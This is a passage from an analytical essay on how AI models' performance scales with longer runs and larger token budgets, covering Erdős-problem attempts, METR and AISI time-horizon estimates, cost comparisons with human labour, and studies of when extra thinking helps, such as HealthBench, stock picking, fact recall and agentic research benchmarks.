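| #571, how many edges a graph can have | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

The results on the last three conjectures support the view that longer runs matter. Every success took at least 20 hours and cost more than the official $300 budget. The second disproof of #1 took 84 hours, nearly as long as the search for the Navier–Stokes proof, but used one main agent rather than 10,000. That agent could delegate work to other agents, so even these runs did not always follow a single line of thought.

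The table omits 56 conjectures that Astra failed to resolve in 172 completed attempts, with two to five attempts at each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $1,000 each. The original test cost about $20,000 in total. Spending 11 times as much raised the number of conjectures resolved from two to five, which increased the share resolved by about 4 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending. Some of the money paid for repeated attempts and some for longer ones, so this small gain isn't due to length alone.

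Rybin had earlier estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro solves minor open problems 0.4% of the time. He asked whether the model could solve 0.4% of the problems or had a 0.4% chance of solving each one, and thought it was mostly the first. The repeated attempts with Astra suggest the same, because it solved two of the conjectures every time and never solved most of the others. More attempts or longer runs are therefore most useful on the few problems it solved only some of the time, such as #1, #548 and #571.

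The costs also roughly test the two simplest explanations for why accuracy rises with thinking. If Astra had the same chance of success with every dollar it spent, the standard deviation of its costs on one conjecture would equal the average. If it instead solved each conjecture at a fixed threshold of spending, its costs on that conjecture would all be the same. The standard deviation is about half the average for #74 and a fifth for #126. This fits the idea that a model needs an unpredictable amount of work to find an approach and then a steadier amount to carry it out. The six disproofs of #74 seem to use three distinct arguments, so Astra didn't always find the same approach. But ten runs with varying settings can't firmly establish this two-stage explanation.

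Part of that steadier work is writing the proof in Lean, which can take far more effort than working out the mathematics. The 18-page unit-distance proof took 1.2 million lines of code when others translated it into Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relies on. So the hours in the table overstate how long Astra needed to find the ideas. Even if a model can solve a problem on paper, its budget might run out before it produces a proof that Lean accepts.

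### Longer runs or stronger models?

Adamczewski and Bloom's test is good evidence that better models matter, even though Astra resolved only two conjectures that the other models didn't. Astra resolved #74 and #126 in all ten of its attempts, for no more than $271 each time. The other four models tried both conjectures with $300 and failed. Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be luck, and the other models had at least as much to spend as Astra needed.

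The August problems suggest a smaller difference between models. Alpöge, who had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, gave Fable the ten problems that Astra had solved. Fable solved five of them within a day, working on its own from a generic prompt and without internet access. The mathematician Elliot Glazer took this as support for the suspicion that Astra was not much better than Sol, and that OpenAI had simply made a concerted effort to get results from it.

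But Fable was working on problems that another model had just solved. It solved none of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures, which nobody had solved before. The two tests also differ in format and budget, but the gap between five out of ten and none out of 68 shows how much it helps to know in advance that a model can solve a problem. Thezvi similarly compares the problems to security flaws, which weaker models can often find once someone shows them the right piece of code.

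Not every model could solve these problems, even when given one that another model could solve. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who had worked on one of the ten problems for years, tried it with GPT-5.5 about a month before the announcement, and the model made little progress. Astra solved it, and Fable appears to have solved it too.

The evidence for longer runs is strongest where the model and the problem stay the same. On the unit-distance problem, more thinking raised the success rate to almost half. On Erdős's other problems, Astra resolved three conjectures only in runs that cost more than $300. Navier–Stokes is weaker evidence despite its scale, because the model, the number of agents and the length of the run all changed at once. OpenAI used a model that it described as significantly more capable than Astra, and we don't know whether that model would have found the proof with 100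 agents or in ten hours.

A stronger model with a modest dollar budget better explains most of the October results. But the runs were still long by Leech and colleagues' estimate. Its low end, 1 million tokens, is 15 times the length of the longest chain that DeepSeek-R1 could write during training, and its high end is about 300 times that length. A model that could think for only a few minutes might have solved far fewer of the 4,000 problems. OpenAI could probably check this without new runs by plotting how many of the 372 results its model had reached after each amount of compute.

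## How does the length of task a model can finish grow with its budget?

To measure how the length of task a model can finish grows with its budget, researchers use tasks that skilled people have already been timed doing. The mathematical results of 2026 can't show this growth, because nobody knows in advance how long an open problem would take a person. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the human completion time of tasks at which a model's predicted success rate is 50% or 80%. METR estimates it by fitting an S-curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer.

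METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour the model can replace, so a two-hour horizon refers to work that takes a person two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. The human times mostly come from contractors who are new to the project and probably need longer than someone who knows it well. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

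### Why a small gain in accuracy can mean much longer tasks

Unlike accuracy, a time horizon has no upper limit, and the same improvement can look much larger on this scale. Suppose a model's accuracy rises by $a$ points with each tenfold increase in tokens and falls by $b$ points with each tenfold increase in task length. The horizon $h$ at any fixed success rate then grows with the token budget $B$ as

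$$h \propto B^{\,a/b}$$

If $a$ is 13 and $b$ is 20, using ten times the tokens adds 13 points of accuracy and makes the horizon 4.5 times as long. When accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of tokens, the horizon grows as a power of tokens, though only over the range where both straight lines hold.

Reliability on single steps has a similar effect. A model that has to get every step right finishes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, where $p$ is its chance of success on each. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this to calculate the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

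$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each time a model's error rate per step halves, the length of task it can finish doubles. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles that length, even though the gain would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions.

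*Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* uses this reasoning to defend heavy spending on compute. Even if each further point of accuracy per step takes exponentially more compute, the gain in task length may be worth it. The post originally overstated the effect. As a commenter pointed out, success on a task of fixed length is only a polynomial in $p$, but the longest feasible task does grow faster than linearly.

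Whether a longer horizon is worth the extra tokens depends on how quickly errors fall. If a model halves its error rate by writing ten times as many tokens per step, its horizon doubles. A task of the new length has twice as many steps, each using ten times the tokens, so it takes 20 times as many tokens in total. At that rate, the horizon grows only as the 0.23 power of the total number of tokens.

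The formula also assumes that the error rate stays constant during a task, and for some models it doesn't. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* had models keep a running total of numbers that they looked up in a list. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step but made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, models made more new mistakes. Models trained to think first didn't have this weakness. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in one response without reasoning tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 completed more than 100. The two models also differ in training, but this is still strong evidence that thinking can greatly increase the number of easy steps a model can complete in a row.

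On realistic tasks, step-by-step reliability explains less. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* assumed a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, so the first was less than a fifth of the second, though with wide margins of error. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since dropped that assumption, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that a curve on which the risk falls as a task continues fitted every model better.

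But as Zhao proved, such a curve can't show whether the risk changes during a task or only differs between tasks. METR's results suggest that tasks of similar length differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

This uncertainty matters most for work that needs high reliability. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long.

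### How many tokens a longer task needs

Longer tasks take more tokens even in the most efficient successful runs. AISI examined 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, and found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one, including text the model re-read. This minimum grows roughly as the 0.7 to 1.0 power of the time a human needs for the task, so an eight-hour task takes about four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend.

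AISI's own examples don't fit these exponents. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies human time by 60 and tokens by roughly 1,000, which gives an exponent of about 1.7. The examples may be imprecise, or the exponent may apply the other way round, with human time growing as the 0.7 to 1.0 power of tokens. Tokens would then grow as the 1.0 to 1.4 power of human time.

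Taking the success that used the smallest budget removes much of the wasted effort, but it can bias the slope in either direction. The software data include models from as early as March 2023, which wrote little and could solve only short tasks, so short tasks may seem to need especially small budgets. But the long tasks that models have solved are probably the ones that suit them best, which makes long tasks seem to need smaller budgets than they usually do.

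### What a larger budget does for the same model

AISI also estimated how horizons on its cybersecurity tasks change with the token budget. For each budget, it counted a run as a success only if the model solved the task within that budget, then fitted an 80% horizon to the results. The budgets again include re-read text.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 0.65 |
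| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | 0.60 |

The frontier's horizon grew 7-fold with 20 times the tokens, which gives an exponent of $\ln 7 / \ln 20$, or about 0.65. At that rate, doubling the horizon takes 2.9 times as many tokens. Rounding in the two horizons alone could place the exponent between about 0.55 and 0.77.

The exponent could be higher if measured against only the tokens the model writes. If re-reading grows with the square of the text written, a 20-fold increase in total tokens means only 4.5 times as much new text, and the exponent would be 1.3. Software that summarises old text keeps re-reading from growing that fast, so the exponent probably lies between 0.65 and 1.3.

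Most of this gain probably comes from giving runs enough tokens to finish rather than making each step more reliable. Reliability alone would produce an exponent of 0.65 only if writing ten times as many tokens per step cut a model's error rate about 70-fold. A simpler explanation is that 2.5 million tokens was too few for many runs that could have succeeded with more. The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

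The budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months when models had 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models gain more from the larger budget.

The tokens needed for a task grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, while the horizon grows as tokens to the power of 0.65. If tokens were the only constraint, the first relation would mean that 20 times the tokens reaches tasks 20 to 72 times as long, but the frontier horizon grew only 7-fold. The first relation compares different tasks, each solved by whichever model used the fewest tokens, and leaves out every failure. The second measures how much a model's horizon grows when it is given more tokens, and it includes tasks that the model can't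 solve at any budget. To raise its 80% horizon, the model has to solve four out of five tasks of the new length, including those that take far more than the minimum number of tokens.

METR has found much smaller returns on software tasks. When METR (2026) raised the budget of Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task, the preliminary estimate of its time horizon barely changed. If the horizon grew with budget raised to the power of 0.65, it would have increased 2.5-fold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a budget of 32 million tokens but improved only modestly beyond 5 million.

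These models are older than the best ones AISI tested, but the difference in feedback may matter more. In McFadyen and colleagues' account of the capture-the-flag tests, the model gets feedback on whether it has succeeded and can continue if it hasn't. METR's agents usually decide when to submit, so a larger budget can't help if they stop early. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

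Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. AISI's 14-hour figure is for different tasks, but it probably also depends on a small number of long ones.

### Ord's case that longer tasks cost more per hour

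If extra spending on a model brings diminishing returns, longer horizons might cost more than anyone wants to pay. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* tested this with a METR chart that plots 50% horizon against spending per task. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives the cost per hour of work, measured in the hours a human would need.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1. A model's curve is steeper than that at first, so doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon, and the hourly cost falls. Ord calls the point where the slope drops to 1 the sweet spot, because the hourly cost is lowest there. Further along, Ord marks a saturation point where the slope has fallen to 0.1, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

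| Model | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost further along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 for 1.5-hour tasks |

The human engineers on the chart cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5's total cost per task rises 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, while its horizon grows 2.7-fold. The horizon therefore grows with cost to the power of about 0.3, less than half AISI's exponent.

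Models with longer horizons had higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend. But the chart covers only a few models, and the prices for the two expensive ones, o3 and GPT-5, are estimates based on o1 that Ord suspects are several times too high.

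### Are models getting more expensive relative to people?

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord for Redwood Research, argued that spending matters as a share of human cost, since larger tasks need more work. Greenblatt expected a model's spending to grow in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as the task approaches the limit of the model's ability. A better model moves that limit to longer tasks, so total spending rises even if the cost for each hour the task would take a human doesn't. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from moving the limit in this way, with olympiad mathematics as a likely exception. Greenblatt used invented data to illustrate the argument.

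Anders Cairns Woodruff's later analysis of METR's records supports Greenblatt, and is listed among the sources for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Woodruff took the tasks that each model had solved near its 50% horizon and compared the cost of the tokens with the cost of human work on the same tasks. For current frontier models, the tokens typically cost about 3% as much as the human work, and this ratio hadn't risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. When Woodruff counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, the 50% horizon still doubled about every three months.

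Woodruff also explains why Ord's hourly costs are so much higher. The 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so solving a few very long ones raises it. Ord's method divides the budget needed for those long tasks by the much shorter horizon. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on each one- to two-hour task it solved, but needed a budget of more than $10 per task before its measured horizon reached that range. Woodruff estimates that this makes Ord's figures 9 to 64 times too high.

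Woodruff's 3% is a better estimate of the cost of successful work, but it leaves out failures. If a model succeeds half the time and a failure costs as much as a success, each success costs about 6% of the human price, plus the cost of checking which attempts worked. METR's records give only a combined total of input and output tokens, so Woodruff assumed an even split. This seems likely to overstate the cost because agents read far more than they write, but the resulting estimates roughly matched the exact costs of a few tasks.

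Ord's reading has another problem, which affects the shape of the curves. METR ran each model once with a large budget and counted every run that hadn't finished by a given point as a failure. A model told that it had a small budget might do better. GPT-5 and some others submitted many answers only when reminded that their tokens were running out, so their curves jump at the end. Horizons at low budgets are therefore probably too low, and the corresponding hourly costs too high.

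AISI's figures have the same weakness, because AISI also scored long runs at earlier points. If models told they had 2.5 million tokens could reach three hours instead of two, the frontier exponent would fall from 0.65 to 0.51. The bias is probably smaller than in METR's data, because a model gains little by waiting to submit the hidden string once it has found it.

Ord's more general point, that pushing one model further raises its hourly cost, still holds wherever the exponent is below 1. The table shows what would happen if a model that now costs 3% of human labour had 100 times its current budget:

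| Exponent | Horizon multiplied by | Hourly cost multiplied by | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (AISI's frontier estimate) | 20 | 5 | 15% |
| 0.33 (Greenblatt's example) | 4.6 | 22 | 65% |
| 0 (a plateau) | 1 | 100 | 300% |

Greenblatt gives the middle exponent, at which eight times the compute doubles the horizon, as an example of what might happen on easily checked tasks once returns have started to diminish. It is close to the 0.3 implied by Ord's figures for GPT-5. None of these exponents comes from a budget increase as large as 100-fold, and the 3% comes from software tasks while the 0.65 comes from cybersecurity. Still, the current cost is low enough that companies could raise budgets considerably before models became more expensive than people, provided longer runs keep helping.

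### Higher spending at the frontier and falling prices behind it

Greenblatt's distinction can't explain rising spending on a benchmark whose questions stay the same size. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the improvement on three such benchmarks was associated with higher spending. They fitted the log-odds of a correct answer against the date, then repeated the fit while holding the cost of running the benchmark constant.

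On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the first fit gave an improvement of 1.30 a year and the second gave 0.68, so about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. These fits cover models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. For the seven models that set new records, the improvement was 1.00 a year. If we compare that rate with 0.68, higher spending accounts for only about a third of the progress. The same comparison gives about a tenth on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, and on a mock AIME.

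The fit suggests that some of the progress on GPQA Diamond would have been slower at a fixed price. It doesn't directly measure what longer thinking added, since larger models also cost more, and it can't show that the spending caused the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

Over the same period, matching an existing score became much cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give Epoch AI's newer estimate of 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question. The cost of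 matching a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

A task that is too expensive when a model first manages it may soon become affordable. At AISI's frontier exponent, doubling the length of task a model can finish takes 2.9 times as many tokens. If prices fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, they fall by a factor of 2.9 in five months. However, that estimate comes from mathematics, science questions and games such as chess. Costs may fall more slowly for agents on long tasks, which have to re-read their work, run programs and recover from mistakes.

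## Are the returns smaller where answers cannot be checked?

The clearest gains from very long runs have come on tasks where a model can check its work, for instance by running a program or submitting a proof to a proof checker. This suggests the hypothesis that extra thinking helps when a model can tell a better attempt from a worse one.

A simple calculation makes this precise. Suppose a model writes $n$ drafts whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and keeps the draft it rates highest. If $\rho$ is the correlation between its ratings and the true quality, the expected improvement over a single draft is

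$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the average value of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.5 for 10 drafts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A model with perfect judgement ($\rho = 1$) therefore gains $1.5\sigma$ from ten drafts, and a model whose ratings are worthless ($\rho = 0$) gains nothing at any budget. The formula treats the drafts as independent, but a model that revises a single draft faces the same problem, because it has to recognise which changes to keep.

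This hypothesis concerns answers that the model cannot check during the run, even if an examiner with an answer key can easily grade them.

### Telling a model whether it is right

McFadyen and colleagues did the cleanest test, comparing runs that differed only in whether they included feedback. The table shows how much the success rate rose from the first answer to the end of the run.

| Benchmark | Gain with feedback | Gain without | Could the model run programs? |
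|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 points | 9.3 points | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 points | 12.7 points | Yes |
| HealthBench | 15.7 points | 12.7 points | No |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 points | 8.4 points | Yes |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 points | 5.3 points | Yes |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and the difference was much larger on Humanity's Last Exam. This mostly fits the hypothesis, because on that exam the model had only its own judgement to check its answers. A model that can run programs already has some way to test its work, so feedback adds little.

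Feedback seems to work mainly by stopping models from settling on a wrong answer. Nearly all runs on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback ended with the model repeating itself, while with feedback only 46% ended that way and half ended in a right answer. Successful runs took slightly more submissions with feedback, so it made searches longer. Feedback also let models rule out wrong guesses, which is easier than reasoning their way to the answer.

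The 9.3 points without feedback include some outside help, because a run counted as correct if any of its answers was right. A model working alone has to choose one answer to submit. In a small pilot, another language model chose among the answers and recovered much of the accuracy lost by having to choose on some benchmarks, so models have some ability to judge answers without being told which are right.

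### Medical advice

HealthBench is the exception in the table. Doctors wrote a list of criteria for each medical conversation, each worth points, and an AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points to the average score. Models often wrote a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last answer instead of the best, results fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark.

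A model with poor judgement would behave that way, but the simple hypothesis doesn't explain why feedback helped so little. In one condition, the software gave the model each answer's score, so the model could tell which answer was best but not which criteria it had missed. In nearly all runs in both conditions, the model ended up submitting essentially the same answer several times. By then, $\sigma$ in the formula was close to zero, and a model can't gain by choosing among drafts that are all alike.

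The grading was also noisy. Measured against two stronger AI judges, the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1. It scored too high about as often as too low, so McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out. But they don't cancel when only the best of several scores counts, because the best score tends to be a lucky one. Suppose an answer deserves 0.25 and the pass mark is 0.38, as it was for the table. The judge would pass it 29% of the time, and if the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 97% of the time. The real errors clustered on particular conversations, so the effect was smaller. Still, luck probably explains part of the apparent decline from best answer to last, and part of the improvement when ten fresh runs shared the budget.

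Noise can't explain the plateau, though. The curve follows the best score so far, which noisy grading pushes up as answers accumulate.

### Picking shares

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested models on stock picking, where feedback arrives only after the decision. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, three small models scored 100 American shares using price data, news, or news with company names removed. A simulated fund bought the ten shares with the highest scores, bet against the ten with the lowest, and held each position for five days. For each model and each kind of input, Chen and Wang compared the model's lowest reasoning setting with the setting named "low", which gave nine comparisons. The experiment produced over 800,000 predictions.

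More reasoning gave no reliable gain after trading costs in any of the nine comparisons. Six estimates were positive and three were negative. The study is much less precise than its number of predictions suggests, because all the predictions for one day are combined into a single return. The smallest margin of error was about ±0.043% a day, or 11% a year. Chen and Wang consider a gain of 0.0025% a day, or about 0.6% a year, worthwhile. They would need about 300 years of similar data to narrow the margin to that size.

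They do report harm in one case. When they ran each model three times on 48 of the dates, low reasoning cost DeepSeek-Flash 0.09% a day on news without names. This is weak evidence that reasoning made the decisions worse, because the same comparison over the full year showed a small gain, and repeated runs on the same dates add no new market days.

Some of the models barely reasoned. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, averaged 46 reasoning tokens per task, including tasks with reasoning turned off. But DeepSeek-Flash averaged about 17,000 across its four settings, and its maximum setting didn't reliably beat no reasoning either. An earlier study of Indian shares, *When Reasoning Fails* (2025), found no advantage for a reasoning model, but it allowed the model only 512 tokens of thinking.

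Share prices are also a poor test of the hypothesis because they are hard to predict. If the available information is almost useless for predicting next week's prices, the best analysis is hardly better than a careless one, and thinking longer can't help much whether or not the model gets feedback.

### Remembering facts

Thinking considerably helps models recall facts, even though recall seems to offer little scope for reasoning, since a model either has a fact stored or doesn't. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study from Google Research and the Technion, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing name or date, without letting it think. Then they asked about the fact in both directions, such as which band first played at a certain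 club and where that band first played, with two phrasings for each. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it usually answered all four questions correctly.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without thinking, couldn't reliably recall a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled, and at most 20% of the facts the model didn't seem to have stored. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for facts from rarely visited pages and 11 points for facts from popular ones.

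The 40% to 65% figure is probably somewhat too high. The study selected facts that had failed a test, and a fact close to the pass mark can fail one test and pass the next without any extra thinking. Requiring four right answers also magnifies small changes. If a model's chance of answering each question correctly rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of getting all four right rises from 41% to 66%.

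Recall may not be a counterexample to the hypothesis, even though nobody tells the model whether it has remembered correctly, because models can often recognise an answer that they can't produce. They did worse when Calderon and colleagues reversed a question, but in multiple-choice form the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones. A model that thinks of several candidates may therefore be able to pick out the right one. Calderon and colleagues didn't test whether thinking works this way, but they found that answers became more consistent when models thought, which rules out the idea that thinking helps mainly by making guesses more varied.

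However, a model's memory isn't a reliable check. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

These studies compared thinking with no thinking, so they don't show whether models recall more facts when they think longer. Results from older models suggest that accuracy soon stops improving. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2%.

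### Research with a score to improve

Some AI research has a measurable goal, such as making a program faster or reducing a trained model's error. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts seven such problems. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts. The experts therefore gained more from extra time than the 2024 agents did, even though both could measure their progress.

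Agents have improved greatly since then. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each task starts from a program or model that works but performs poorly, and the agent can test every change it makes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 out of 1, and the next best model scored 0.50. The strongest predictor of an agent's final score was how persistently it measured, edited and measured again, not the quality of its first attempt. Success may also explain some of that persistence, since an agent whose changes keep working has more reason to continue.

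Many models stopped early, while others ran out of time without producing a valid result. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.36. An agent therefore needs a measurable score and also has to keep using it.

A few months later, *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven mostly newer models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.74 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.66, though different agent software may account for some of the improvement. On average, the models finished a run with between 80% and 99% of the best score they had reached. On HealthBench, by contrast, models often abandoned their best answers. An agent that can measure its work can go back to an earlier version when a change makes things worse.

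Li and colleagues examined each model's best solution to each task and judged only three of the 252 to be new approaches. The rest adapted or combined known techniques, and the researchers call the agents "engineering optimizers".

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project shows how much an AI agent can achieve when it can measure its results reliably. According to VentureBeat, the agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains it for about five minutes and keeps the change only if the model's prediction error falls. One overnight run of 126 experiments reduced the error from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte of text. Fortune (2026) reports that in a longer run, the agent tried 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster.

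Only about 3% of the agent's ideas worked, so it would have achieved little without a way to discard the rest. With that many experiments, a few of the 20 successes may have been due to chance, but the gain on a larger model shows that at least some were real. This run is much better evidence for long runs than for long thinking, since the agent spent much of the two days training models.

### Twelve hours and beyond

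*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, gives the fullest picture of how scores change over many hours with feedback. Five models worked on 134 tasks for 12 hours each, with three runs per task. The tasks came from six areas, including software, science, formal mathematics and games. Agents could test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge for feedback. Averaged over the tasks, the best score so far closely followed

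$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is time, $S_{\max}$ is the score the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it gets halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how steep it is. This is an S-curve on a logarithmic time axis, so its middle looks like a log-linear gain.

The same formula fitted smaller sets of tasks run for 28 and 72 hours. When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour curves, it predicted the rest to within one point. The S-curve's typical error was 0.39 points, against 0.72 for a straight line on the logarithmic axis, though the S-curve has an extra parameter to adjust. An average of many scores that can never fall will usually be smooth, which makes the close fit less remarkable.

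One of the six areas is professional work in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Its 19 tasks have no single right answer, and many use detailed marking schemes with several rounds of feedback, much like a client's comments on a draft. Scores on these tasks followed the same form of curve, which suggests that models can improve such work by spending longer on it. Getting useful criticism during the run seems to matter more than whether the subject has exact answers. But the researchers chose tasks on which an agent can keep improving, so the results may not carry over to professional work in general.

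### Research that experts have to judge

Much research has no score to improve, so someone has to decide which experiments would answer the question and whether the results are worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

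Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped ideas after small, weak tests and built their papers on what was left. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

The two agents also spent less than half of their model budgets, one just over a third and the other about 40%. At the original five-day deadline, both judged their own papers too weak to accept, so the researchers gave them another day. Neither paper improved enough to pass its agent's own review. The extra day is the closest the study comes to testing a larger budget, and it was a small increase late in the project.

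The agents did get feedback from AI reviewers. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside tool gave more favorable reviews, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight.

This doesn't settle whether AI reviewers can judge research, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Repeated rejections also give an agent little information about which version is better, which it would need in order to improve. The tool listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important.

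A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that is unlikely to explain such low scores. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. No study yet seems to have had experts grade the same model's research at several budgets, so nobody knows whether the quality of this kind of work stays flat as the budget grows or rises from a very low level.

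### Noise, training or a real limit

Noisy grading can hide a gain, and in the share-picking study it probably would have hidden any gain of realistic size. It does not explain the other weak results well, because on HealthBench it would have made the curve rise, and both people and AI reviewers could see the faults in the two research papers.

The case for a real limit is strongest where the model lacks information it needs. Thinking recovered few facts that a model hadn't stored, and no amount of thinking can extract next week's share prices from data that don't contain them. On these tasks, a search engine or a new experiment would help more than a larger token budget.

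Lack of training could explain much of the rest. Models learned to reason at length through training with rewards that a program can compute, so they have probably had far less practice at improving medical advice or research plans over many hours. This would explain why they repeat themselves or stop with most of their budget left. But models also stopped early on AutoLab, where they could measure every change, so persistence seems to be a separate skill that some models have learned better than others. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably judge research, developers could use their judgments as rewards. If such training made HealthBench scores keep rising past 16,000 tokens, the current plateau would be due to how models are trained rather than a limit on what thinking can do.

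## What would days of thinking instead of minutes buy a single instance?

Most measurements so far come from runs of minutes or hours. A few agents have worked for days, mostly on software, and their results are the best starting point for estimating what a single instance (one running copy of a model) would gain from thinking that long.

### Rebuilding programs without their source

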